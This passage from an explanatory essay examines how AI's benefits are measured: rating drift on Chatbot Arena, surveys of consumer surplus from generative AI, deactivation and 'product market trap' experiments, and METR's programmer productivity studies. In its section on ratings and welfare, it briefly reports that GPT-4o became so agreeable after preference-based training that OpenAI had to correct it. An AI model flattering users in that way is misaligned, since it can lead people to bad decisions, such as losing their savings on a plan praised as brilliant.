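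But Arena identified voters by network address, so the "same voter" may be several people. A university network may serve hundreds of students, and if sceptical students replace enthusiastic ones, votes from that address become harsher without any student becoming a harsher judge. Someone who votes at home and later at work counts as a new voter the second time. This makes it harder to separate changes in individuals from changes in the pool of voters, although it seems unlikely to produce both patterns by itself.

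If the voters changed, they may have raised their bar, or they may have read more closely and noticed more mistakes, which would lower the quality they perceived. Chen and colleagues could not tell these two apart. A third possibility is scale drift. A visitor who used to vote for the less bad of two bad answers may have learned to press "both are bad" instead, though her opinion of both answers was the same. In the same month, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 points more likely to be rejections, which fits all three explanations.

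The evidence that better models *caused* the harsher votes is also indirect. Arena chooses which models a visitor sees, so Chen and colleagues could test whether people became harsher just after seeing a strong model. They found that people were, if anything, slightly milder, which is consistent with a standard that moves slowly, such as a long average. Over the whole period, however, model quality on Arena rose almost linearly, so the data cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that grew steadily, such as public irritation with AI. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that nobody has yet run, in which some people would see strong AI and others weak AI before everyone rated the same saved answers.

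### Correcting for the drift

Chen and colleagues showed that Arena's operators could have removed most of the drift without knowing its cause. They used eighteen frozen models, each with at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. On average, rejections of pairs that included a given model rose by 1.40 points a month, and the rise was significant for seventeen of the eighteen. Anyone tracking these models one at a time would have thought that seventeen had got worse.

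For each model, Chen and colleagues then used only the pairs that did not include it to estimate how rejections had changed from month to month. They subtracted those changes from the votes on the model's own pairs, a procedure they call re-anchoring. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

In an invented example, the rejection rate for a set of frozen reference pairs rises from 15% in January to 21% in June. The standard has moved by 6 points, so the site subtracts 6 points from every June figure. Three chatbots all began the year at 12%.

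| Chatbot | January | June | June, corrected | What its maker had done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 18% | 12% | nothing |
| B | 12% | 26% | 20% | cut costs |
| C | 12% | 12% | 6% | improved it |

In the raw votes, A seems to have got worse and C to have stayed the same. After the correction, A has not changed, B is worse by 8 points instead of 14, and C has improved. C is like the typical chatbot company between 2023 and 2024, whose models got much better while the share of rejected answers barely changed.

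The subtraction assumes that everyone's standard moves by the same number of points for every model. On Arena this was roughly true, since the rise was similar for the weakest, middle and strongest thirds of pairs. It can't be true everywhere, because a chatbot with only 4% rejections in June would get a corrected figure of −2%. The subtraction also removes anything else that affects all the models at once, including harder prompts, so its success does not prove that the voters had changed. Saved answers to saved prompts would be a stricter anchor, because only the judges could differ. Survey researchers use a related method, anchoring vignettes, in which respondents rate short descriptions of imaginary people.

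The argument over Claude Code might have been shorter if, during March 2026, the same programmers had been rating both the current tool and an anchor, an older copy that Anthropic's engineers had left unchanged. If scores had fallen only for the current tool, the engineers would have known at once to look for a fault, whereas an equal fall for both would have made habituation the better guess.

### Scientists who rated one idea twice

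Standards can also become more lenient. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to score seven research ideas for overall quality from 0 to 10 on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh was a summary of a published paper in the researcher's own field. This summary was the same both times, but the researchers weren't told to expect a repeat. Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the AI system to favor the kinds of ideas that scientists rated highly in the first round.

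After the adjustment, the AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, but the unchanged human idea scored 0.44 points higher. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted each researcher's change on the human idea from the change on the AI ideas, the average gain became a loss of 0.16. They concluded that the apparent improvement came from drift in the researchers' scoring.

These results are too uncertain to support firm conclusions. The 95% interval for the rise of 0.44 runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise may have been chance. Zhang and colleagues tried seven rules for removing extreme answers, and only one made the rise statistically significant. The interval for the corrected result runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the real gain could be larger than the 0.29 gain in the raw scores. When 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas twice, their scores rose by only 0.13, which was also not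 statistically significant.

The human idea may also have been a poor anchor. On average, nearly three of the six AI ideas appeared in both rounds. The AI ideas that did not repeat scored 0.57 higher in the second round, while all six together scored only 0.29 higher, which implies that the repeated ideas' scores hardly changed. Whatever raised the human idea's score may therefore not have affected them. One possible cause, which Zhang and colleagues raise but could not test fully, is that seeing AI ideas changed what the researchers compared the human idea with. The AI ideas scored substantially lower, so a published idea may have looked better after a researcher had read several of them. If so, subtracting the human idea's rise from the AI ideas' scores could hide a real improvement. An anchor works best when it resembles the things it corrects, as Arena's frozen chatbots did.

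As on Arena, the relative part of the judgments seems to have been steadier. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria. But individual scores were very noisy. The team calculated that one person's two scores for the same idea would have to differ by about 4.4 points out of 10 before anyone could be confident that her opinion had changed.

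Chen and colleagues mention a firmer example of growing leniency, an online labour market where clients' average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in the quality of the work. A freelancer there could get higher ratings for the same work, whereas a chatbot on Arena could become less popular without changing.

### Ratings and welfare

Correcting for the drift gives a better measure of the chatbots, but it's less clear that it better measures how their users are doing. Like the baker after a year with her chatbot, a student may no longer appreciate a frozen model that delighted her in 2023, even though it still explains her chemistry homework just as well. Correcting her ratings would restore the benefit that the raw ratings hide.

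Her needs may have grown as well. By 2024 she may be using chatbots to plan a laboratory project, and an answer that was good enough for homework may be useless for that. In that case, her harsher vote is accurate. Chen and colleagues accept this and say platforms should not remove all drift. They recommend publishing two measures, one against a fixed standard and one against what people currently want. The difference would show how much people's wants had changed, but not whether they had discovered new uses or become harder to please.

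Relative judgments resist drift better but contain less information about welfare. A voter who prefers one answer to another does not reveal whether either helped her. If every model on Arena became half as useful, the rankings could stay the same. The expected score of 78% for later models over earlier ones is good evidence that people would choose the newer answers, but it does not show how many hours those answers saved or whether their advice was sound.

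People can also prefer answers that are bad for them. Zhang and colleagues cite GPT-4o, which became so agreeable after OpenAI updated it using people's preferences that the company had to correct it. A user who enjoys hearing that her business plan is brilliant may rate the chatbot highly and lose her savings. These scores could rise for years while users became worse off, even if the judges' standards stayed the same.

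Arena's voters are also an unusual group, curious enough about AI to compare chatbots without pay, and the size of the drift among ordinary users is unknown. Many of the voters' prompts may have been tests with nothing at stake, so a rejected answer might waste only a few seconds of a voter's time. Every vote also compares one chatbot with another. Arena has never let voters record that they would have managed just as well without either, and the comparison with using no chatbot matters most for judging whether AI has made them better off.

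## What people would have to be paid to give up AI

Economists compare having a chatbot with having none by asking people what they would want in return for going without. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American adults who use AI whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, for a month starting the next morning in exchange for money. They surveyed 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Each person answered yes or no to one offer, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The offers were hypothetical, so nobody received money or had to stop using AI.

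A person's *willingness to accept*, or WTA, is the smallest payment for which she would give something up. It measures her *consumer surplus*, the value she gets from a good beyond what she pays for it. Suppose the baker pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $50 to her. If she gave it up, she would lose $50 in value but save $20, so she would want at least $30, which is her surplus. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts the $20 she pays, and it would count almost nothing if her chatbot were free. Brynjolfsson and colleagues want to add consumer surplus to GDP in a measure they call GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits.

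### From yes-or-no answers to billions of dollars

To turn the answers into a value, Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a logit curve, an S-shaped curve for the chance that a user accepts an offer of p dollars:

chance of accepting p = Λ(α + β ln p), where Λ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The median WTA is the offer that half of users would accept. Λ equals one half when the expression inside it is zero, so:

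median WTA = e^(−α/β)

For the mean, they added up the share of users who would refuse each amount, from nothing to $500:

mean WTA = ∫ from 0 to 500 of [1 − Λ(α + β ln p)] dp

This works because someone who wants $30 refuses every offer below $30 and so adds 30 to the sum. Anyone who wants more than $500 counts as wanting $500. Multiplying the mean by the number of adult users and by twelve months gives the country's annual surplus.

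| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The surplus is many times the estimated $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide spent on such tools in 2025. *What is generative AI worth?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page that tracks the figures, puts the surplus at $183 billion for July 2026, up 58% in a year. The average valuation per user fell slightly between March and July, so the number of users must have grown by more than 6% in those four months. New users who use AI only occasionally could have lowered the average even if no existing user's valuation changed.

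The mean is more than ten times the median because a minority of users refuse very large sums. A curve with β at about 0.41 reproduces both of the March 2026 figures, and on that curve about 70% of the mean comes from refusals of offers above $100. The national total therefore depends heavily on people who turn down large hypothetical offers, and on where the offers stop. Extending the same curve to $1,000 would raise the mean to about $200 and the total to about $280 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that 12% of respondents refused even $500, so the total may be too low. But the curve that matches their mean has 17% or 18% refusing $500, so the curve may overstate the value below the cap.

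The growth rate is less certain than it looks because the 2025 total assumes that 48% of adults used AI, a share taken from a separate survey early that year. By August 2025, the share in that survey had risen to 55%. Using 55%, the mid-2025 surplus would be about $133 billion, and the increase by March 2026 would be 29% rather than 48%, nearly all of it from higher valuations. The 2025 median is also uncertain, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a different figure, $2.27, in their text. Valuations have clearly risen, though, since the median was only $0.52 in a smaller survey in late 2024.

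### A question that starts from a life with AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose WTA because their respondents already had the tools, and economists generally consider it the right measure for things people already have. The alternative is *willingness to pay* (WTP), the most a person would pay to obtain something. Because the two measures start from different baselines, life without the chatbot for WTP and life with it for WTA, loss aversion is enough to make them differ.

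Let m be what a month with the chatbot is worth to the baker in itself, apart from any comparison with what she is used to, and let it be $20. Let ρ (rho) be the extent to which she treats having the chatbot as normal, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. If she keeps it, she feels a gain of (1 − ρ)m. If she gives it up, she feels a loss of λρm, where λ is her degree of loss aversion. The payment has to cover the difference between the two:

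WTA = (1 − ρ)m + λρm = m[1 + (λ − 1)ρ]

With λ at 2, her WTA is $20 when ρ is 0 and $40 when ρ is 1. Someone who has never had the chatbot starts with ρ at 0 and would pay up to $20 for it if she regards the payment as ordinary spending. If parting with money also feels like a loss, she would pay only m/λ, or $10. The same chatbot can thus be worth $10, $20 or $40, depending on the question and on whom the economist asks. Such gaps can also arise without loss aversion, because a person's WTP cannot exceed what she can afford, while her WTA can.

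In a 1990 experiment, people valued a coffee mug differently depending on whether the experimenters had told them it was already theirs. Reck and Seibold (2026), who study what such effects mean for policy in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, note that experimenters also measure the sum of money that people like just as much as being given the good. This sum tends to be closer to WTP than to WTA, which suggests that people mostly feel the loss of the good rather than the loss of the money. In the example, $20 is then a better guess for the baker's WTP than $10.

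Now suppose 100 million people are in the baker's position and the chatbot stays the same. Each month, what they consider normal moves half of the remaining way toward having the chatbot.

| Month | ρ | WTA per month | Measured surplus at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $20 | $24 billion |
| 2 | 0.5 | $30 | $36 billion |
| 3 | 0.75 | $35 | $42 billion |
| 4 | 0.875 | $37.50 | $45 billion |
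| Eventually | 1 | $40 | $48 billion |

The surplus doubles even though the chatbot gives the same people the same answers to the same questions. Chatbot Arena users seem to have judged answers more harshly as they got used to good ones. Here, getting used to a chatbot makes people demand more money to give it up. Reference drift can therefore lower AI's ratings while raising estimates of its surplus.

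Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that biases in the answers are probably similar in every wave, so changes over time are more informative than levels. That is a good defence against the worry that people exaggerate hypothetical sums, provided they exaggerate equally each time. It doesn't help if ρ has risen between waves, because the error then grows along with the measured surplus.

In the formula, drift of this kind can multiply a person's WTA by at most λ, or about 2. That could account for the whole 27% rise in the mean, but hardly for the rise in the median, which more than tripled between July 2025 and March 2026 and was more than twenty times as high as in late 2024. Medians this close to zero are imprecise, and new users joined in the meantime, but something besides habituation probably contributed.

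### Three reasons for a higher price

The value m is the difference between what a month with the chatbot is worth to a person and what a month without it is worth. Her WTA can therefore rise because the month with the chatbot has improved, because she has come to treat having it as normal, or because the month without it has got worse. Suppose that when the baker begins, a month is worth $120 to her with the chatbot and $100 without it. Each of the changes below doubles her WTA.

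| What changed | Month with AI | Month without AI | ρ | WTA | Gain over never having had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | $120 | $100 | 0 | $20 | $20 |
| The chatbot improved | $140 | $100 | 0 | $40 | $40 |
| She came to treat it as normal | $120 | $100 | 1 | $40 | $20 |
| She came to depend on it | $120 | $80 | 0 | $40 | $20 |

In the last row, the baker has forgotten how to do her accounts and cancelled her old software, and her suppliers now expect an answer within the hour. Going without the chatbot has become harder, though her life with it is no better than it was. This is comparison drift, and it raises her WTA as if she had benefited more.

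Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour the first explanation, saying that higher valuations are unsurprising given how much the models improved. That is plausible, because people can do more with a better model. They also found that how often people use AI is the best predictor of how much they would want to be paid to give it up. After adjusting for other characteristics, the median for regular users was $36.90 a month higher than for infrequent ones, and using AI at work added $9.10. But this pattern fits all three explanations, because frequent users have the most to gain from better models, have had the most chance to get used to AI and have probably dropped the most alternatives.

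A longer period without AI might help to separate them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that people would want more than twelve times the monthly sum to go without AI for a year. If the price came mostly from habit or dependence, it seems likelier that they would want less than that, because over a year the baker could get used to her old evenings again, relearn bookkeeping and buy new software. Nobody in their surveys was offered a year, so the question is open. They also acknowledge that their estimate leaves out parts of welfare, including the profits of AI companies and side effects such as digital addiction and the loss or gain of expertise.

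The surplus figure measures roughly what users would lose if AI vanished tomorrow, which a government considering a sudden ban would need to know. Working out how much better AI has made people's lives since 2022 requires the last column of the table, which can't be calculated from WTA alone.

### Whether the pain of losing it should count

Even when ρ has clearly risen, it isn't obvious how much of the extra $20 in the baker's price to disregard. She may be making a mistake, overestimating how much she would miss the chatbot. Or she may be right, and its loss would hurt as much as she expects. Reck and Seibold build this choice into the definition of welfare:

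welfare = value of the good itself + money left over + π × (felt gain or loss)

If π is 1, feelings about gains and losses are a real preference and count in full, and if π is 0, they are a bias that affects what people do but not how well off they are. Economists cannot infer π from people's behaviour, because people act the same way in either case, so whoever does the evaluation has to choose its value.

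Moving a reference point can change a person's welfare in two ways. The *direct effect* is a change in how she feels about the same circumstances, which matters if her feelings count towards her welfare. The *behavioural effect* is a change in what she does, which matters if the feelings are a bias, because the bias may push her further from the choice that is best for her.

In an invented example, a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month and is worth $15 to the baker in itself, so she doesn't buy it. After a free trial, she comes to treat the chatbot as normal, and losing it would feel like losing an extra $10. Cancelling would then feel like a loss of $25, so she pays $20 to keep the subscription. This leaves her $5 a month worse off than before the trial, whether her feelings are a bias or a real preference. If they are a bias, she is buying something that isn't worth its price, and if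 they are a real preference, she is paying an extra $5 to avoid a pain of $10 that the trial created.

Reck and Seibold prove that this agreement holds more generally. Under fairly mild assumptions, moving a reference point changes welfare in the same direction whether π is 0 or 1, but the size of the change can differ. For example, if the company withdraws the chatbot after the trial, the baker loses $10 by one judgement and nothing by the other.

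With a change in price, the two judgements can contradict each other. Suppose the subscription goes up to $30, and the baker cancels.

| How the evaluator treats her feelings | Welfare at $20, when she subscribes | Welfare at $30, when she cancels |
|---|---|---|
| As a bias | −$5 | $0 |
| As a real preference | −$5 | −$10 |

The price rise helps her by $5 if her feelings are a bias, because it stops her from making a bad purchase, and harms her by $5 if they are real. So a tax on AI subscriptions could help or harm the same person, and more data on her behaviour could not show which.

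Reck and Seibold apply their approach to retirement in Germany, where many workers retire at exactly the official "normal" age, which seems to serve as the workers' reference point. They estimate that raising that age improves welfare whether or not reference dependence is a bias. The estimated welfare effect of paying people more to retire later depends strongly on whether it is one.

In the simplest model of loss aversion, a lower reference point never makes a person worse off. The model therefore implies that when people come to treat an unchanged chatbot as normal, measured surplus rises while their welfare stays the same or falls. Reck and Seibold warn, though, that this model builds in that conclusion. If a person is loss averse about two things at once, such as the chatbot's help and the satisfaction of doing the work herself, the effect on welfare can reverse.

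Even if the baker's feelings count as a real preference, the surplus figure does not measure what AI has added. She wants $40 to give up the chatbot, and on that view she would lose $40 if it vanished, but having it would still have brought her only $20.

### Expectations as the reference point

So far, the reference point ρ has risen slowly with experience. In an influential 2006 paper, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin instead took it to be what a person expects. Reck and Seibold explain that this was partly because people in such models would always prefer a low reference point, since it makes everything feel like a gain. To keep people from choosing a low one, Kőszegi and Rabin assumed that expectations are rational, meaning that people correctly foresee what they will choose and what is likely to happen.

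On this view, someone who signed up for a chatbot yesterday and expects to keep it already has a ρ of 1, while a user of three years who knows that her access ends on Friday has a ρ near 0. The wording of the Stanford question then matters a great deal, because a month without AI "starting tomorrow morning" would surprise nearly everyone, and almost all respondents would be giving up something they had counted on. With six months' notice, respondents might ask for less because they would have come to expect the loss. But they could also have made other arrangements by then, so a lower price would not prove that expectations were the cause.

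### Paying people to leave social media

Economists have gone beyond hypothetical offers by paying people to stop using social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised experiment that paid some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the American elections of November 2018. Those who left spent less time online and more on other things, including watching television alone and socialising with friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views, and their subjective well-being rose. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

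Deactivation also reduced the amount participants would want to be paid to give up Facebook again. In the formula above, four weeks away lowers ρ, and WTA falls back toward m. Or they may have found other things to do with the time, or discovered that they had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook. Whatever the explanation, people gave a higher figure in the middle of the habit than after a break, and Allcott and colleagues concluded that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus. People's own valuations can also miss a drawback of leaving, such as the fall in news knowledge.

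A break changes one person's baseline while everyone else keeps using the product. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, changed the baseline to a world in which nobody has the product. They asked American college students who used TikTok or Instagram for three valuations of a four-week break. The students knew their answers might determine real payments and a real deactivation.

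| What would happen | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| The student leaves after the others have been asked to leave | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| All participating students at the university leave together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The usual measure of surplus, in the top row, suggests that both products make their users better off. In the bottom row, the average user would pay to lose the product, as long as the others lost it too. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone, themselves included, to leave.

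The gap between the rows comes from the cost of being left out. Let u(1, X) be a student's utility from using the product when a fraction X of the others use it, and u(0, X) her utility from not using it. The two measures of surplus, leaving prices aside, are:

individual surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

product market surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

Bursztyn and colleagues set u(0, 0), life in a world without the product, to zero. Subtracting one measure from the other then gives u(0, X), which is −$24 − $55 = −$79 for TikTok and −$53 for Instagram. On these figures, the average TikTok user is $24 worse off over four weeks than if the app did not exist, but she would be $79 worse off if she were the only one without it, so she keeps using it.

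The main analysis covered only students willing to take part, 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users, who may have liked the products less than those who declined. But 39% of the Instagram users who declined also said they would prefer a world without Instagram. A general dislike of technology companies does not explain the results, because when Bursztyn and colleagues asked about map apps, users still valued having them around. Students put the chance that the mass deactivation would happen at about 45% for Instagram, and those who thought it likelier valued the product even more negatively. Including students who did not use TikTok raises the average amount students would pay to have everyone leave it from $24 to $43, according to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

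### Partial repeats for AI

Researchers have repeated parts of these experiments with AI. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) looked for a trap among parents of teenagers. In their main experiment, 993 American parents named the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child. Each parent named four prices, one each for if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in a hundred would receive either the subscription or money, depending on the price they had named.

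Parents' average willingness to pay for the same product rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers using AI, an increase of more than 60% from the lowest share to the highest. Parents did not rate AI more highly when they learned that more teenagers used it, which suggests they felt pressure to keep up rather than believing that so many users must be right. Half of the parents also read that high-school students who had used AI for a semester did nearly 20% worse in a later maths test without it. This made them much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills but did not change how much they would pay. Of the parents who had not read about the risk, 44% said they would prefer that no student could use AI tools, compared with 57% of those who had.

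The baker's price could rise in the same way if every other bakery in town answered its customers within a minute. A rising surplus figure may therefore partly reflect the disadvantage of being the only person without AI. This effect may be small in the Stanford figures. At $1.83 per ten points, growth in use from 48% to 56% of adults would add about $1.50 to the price of a three-month subscription, although parents buying for teenagers may be a poor guide to adults at work.

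The parents' study is also weaker evidence of a trap than the TikTok experiment. It asked parents whether they would prefer a world without AI in schools, but with no money at stake, and it didn't ask what they would pay for such a world. Fewer than half preferred it until they had read about the risk. Parents bid for a premium plan, on top of the free chatbots most families could already use, and only the half who passed a test of the bidding rules could continue.

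Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the deactivation experiment in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for two weeks or one day, using a browser extension to block 36 AI sites. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, a small effect of 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking the chatbot. Their working time and emotional state did not change detectably.

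Two weeks after the experiment ended, the same group was still less lonely and reported using AI less. But among the 326 participants who shared their usage records, recorded use did not differ significantly between the two groups. This only partly matches the Facebook study by Allcott and colleagues, which found a large and lasting fall in use. Dropout was also uneven, with 86% of the two-week group completing the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group.

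Zhao and colleagues' main results do not compare how much money participants would have wanted for giving up AI before and after the break, which is the comparison that matters most here. To take part, people had to be willing to stop for $40 a week. On the curve that matches the Stanford figures for March 2026, about a quarter of AI users would refuse that sum, and the share is probably higher among people who use ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day, as these participants had to. The effect of a break is therefore unknown for the people who value AI most, who also contribute most to the $172 billion. Their absence could bias the results in either direction, since they may have the most to lose from a break or the strongest habits to shed. Paying more would bring some of them in, but the most attached users would want far more than an experimenter's budget allows, a problem researchers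 have also had with programmers who refuse to work without AI.

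## Programmers who no longer agree to work without AI

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has twice paid programmers to do about half their work without AI. In early 2025 it found that AI slowed them down, although they believed it had made them faster. When it tried again later that year, enough programmers were reluctant to give up AI, even for some of their tasks, that METR did not trust the result.

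### The first experiment

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects were large, with about 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of the time. The developers reported their own hours, usually recorded their screens, and earned $150 an hour.

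Because the developers described their tasks before the coin flip, AI could not inflate the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. Becker and colleagues calculated:

change in task time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

They adjusted this for the difficulty of the tasks, as measured by the developers' forecasts. Across 246 tasks, using AI increased completion time by 19%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists forecasting an average cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts forecasting 38%.

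The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew fairly well which tasks were long. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is harder to observe because nobody does the same task twice. A developer who has just fixed a bug with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it, and that guess is her baseline. The screen recordings may help explain why these guesses were too long. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and sitting idle. An hour spent that way may feel shorter than an hour of typing, though the study did not test this.

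The slowdown occurred among developers who knew their projects very well and used early-2025 tools, accepting less than 44% of the tools' suggestions. Becker and colleagues said that AI might greatly speed up work on small new projects. They also noted that developers who relied heavily on AI might have been less likely to join the study. They found no clear evidence that this had affected the result, but within a few months this kind of selection became their main problem.

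### The second experiment

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe a larger experiment that began in August 2025. In it, 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The pay was now $50 an hour.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
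| First experiment, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest a speed-up, but they are also compatible with no effect. The change among returning developers since early 2025 could have come from better tools, from more practice with them, or, if the developers had lost some of their unaided skill, from slower work without AI.

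METR (2026) called the new data an unreliable signal and thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay, so the study lost some of the most enthusiastic users. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Another said "my head's going to explode" after doing too much work the old way, and compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

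The lower pay probably made people choosier, though METR thought the main cause was that people expected more from AI. Timing tasks had also become difficult. A developer who spends 20 minutes instructing an AI agent and checking its work, and does something else for the 40 minutes it runs, could honestly report either 20 minutes or an hour.

### How the missing tasks change the result

To illustrate the effect on the estimate, suppose a developer has many tasks of each of six kinds, so that assigning them by coin flip would put about the same mix in both conditions.

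| Kind of task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Does she submit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix a subtle bug | 2 | 2.4 | yes |
| 2. Change a core function | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 3. Update the instructions | 2 | 1.6 | yes |
| 4. Write a set of tests | 4 | 2 | yes |
| 5. Build a settings page | 4 | 1 | no |
| 6. Convert old files to a new format | 6 | 1 | no |

A programmer does six kinds of task. One of each takes her 20 hours in total without AI and 10 with it, so AI cuts her time by 50%. But she keeps settings pages and file conversions out of the study because she would hate to do them by hand. The other four tasks take 10 hours in total without AI and 8 with it, so the measured cut is only 20%.

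Then she abandons the sets of tests whenever she has to write them without AI. The "without AI" average now covers only the first three kinds of task and comes to 2 hours. The "with AI" average still covers four kinds, which take 8 hours in total, so it is also 2 hours. In the study, AI would appear to make no difference. If she had submitted only the first two kinds, it would have appeared to slow her down by 10%.

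Adjusting for forecast difficulty, as the first experiment did, would correct most of the bias from the abandoned tests, because it would account for their length. It could not recover the tasks she never submitted, or the results of a colleague who declined to take part.

METR therefore treats its estimates as a likely lower bound. It adds that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias. But developers withheld the tasks on which they *expected* AI to help most, and the first experiment had shown how wrong such expectations could be. If they were still as wrong in late 2025, AI may have helped about as much on the withheld tasks as on the others, and the small measured gains may have been about right. This is hard to believe of a task that someone expects AI to shorten from 20 hours to two, but easier to believe of one they expect it to shorten from an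 hour to 45 minutes.

This is comparison drift, and it probably began partly as reference drift, as developers got used to AI.

### Work that nobody would do by hand

Some developers also told METR that they now attempted different kinds of task, ones that suited AI agents. Better pay would not solve this problem, because it concerns what "without AI" means. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, separate three things that people may have in mind when they say AI has made them more productive. Let t⁰ and t¹ be the hours a task takes without and with AI, and let x⁰ and x¹ be how many of each task a person does before and after AI arrives. Then:

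uplift on old tasks = Σ t⁰x⁰ ÷ Σ t¹x⁰

uplift on new tasks = Σ t⁰x¹ ÷ Σ t¹x¹

Both ratios measure how many times longer a set of tasks takes without AI, but one uses the tasks people did before AI and the other uses the tasks they do now. The third quantity, uplift in value, is how many times more valuable a person's work becomes after she rearranges her day.

METR (2026) gives an example in an accompanying note. An engineer can write a document in one hour, with or without AI. A pull request (a package of code changes ready for review) takes her five hours without AI and one hour with it. She values a balance of the two, so the value of her day is the square root of documents × pull requests. She always spends half of an eight-hour day on each.

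| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her day before AI | 4 | 0.8 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Her day with AI | 4 | 4 | 24 | 8 |

The uplift is 8 ÷ 4.8, or about 1.7, on her old tasks and 24 ÷ 8, or 3, on her new ones. The value of her day has risen from about 1.8 to 4, an uplift of about 2.2. An experimenter who had her do her current work by hand would find that AI had tripled her productivity. But that work would take her 24 hours by hand, and she would never take it on. If she lost AI, she would go back to writing fewer pull requests.

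This distortion exaggerates the benefit of AI, while the missing tasks hide it. METR's experiments probably fell in between, since developers chose their tasks knowing they might or might not have AI for them. The order of the three figures also depends on assumptions, including that people know how much AI helps with each task, which the developers in early 2025 did not. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, the philosopher Toby Ord criticised the assumptions about how people value their work, and the METR economists replied that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

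Cunningham and Whitfill call work that people do only because AI has made it easy "Cadillac tasks". One of them began building personal apps when an AI model could produce a working one at the first attempt. Work that would have taken him months now took minutes, which felt like a huge gain. But he had built almost no apps before, even after earlier AI tools made it easier, so the apps can't have been worth much effort to him. Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that such tasks partly explain why workers feel two to ten times more productive while economic growth remains modest.

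### What programmers report

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals because respondents don't have to stop using AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three different ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. Some of the time saved may have been on tasks that mattered less.

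METR had reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, and METR was confident that the two whose finished work it could look at had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first experiment.

Respondents also said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. The 1.3 is close to what the developers in the first experiment believed at about that time, when they were actually slower with AI. If people still overstated by the same factor in 2026, a reported doubling would mean a true gain of about a third. But that factor may have changed, since people may have become better judges with experience or forgotten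 how quickly they once worked without AI. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare this year's forecasts with next year's answers.

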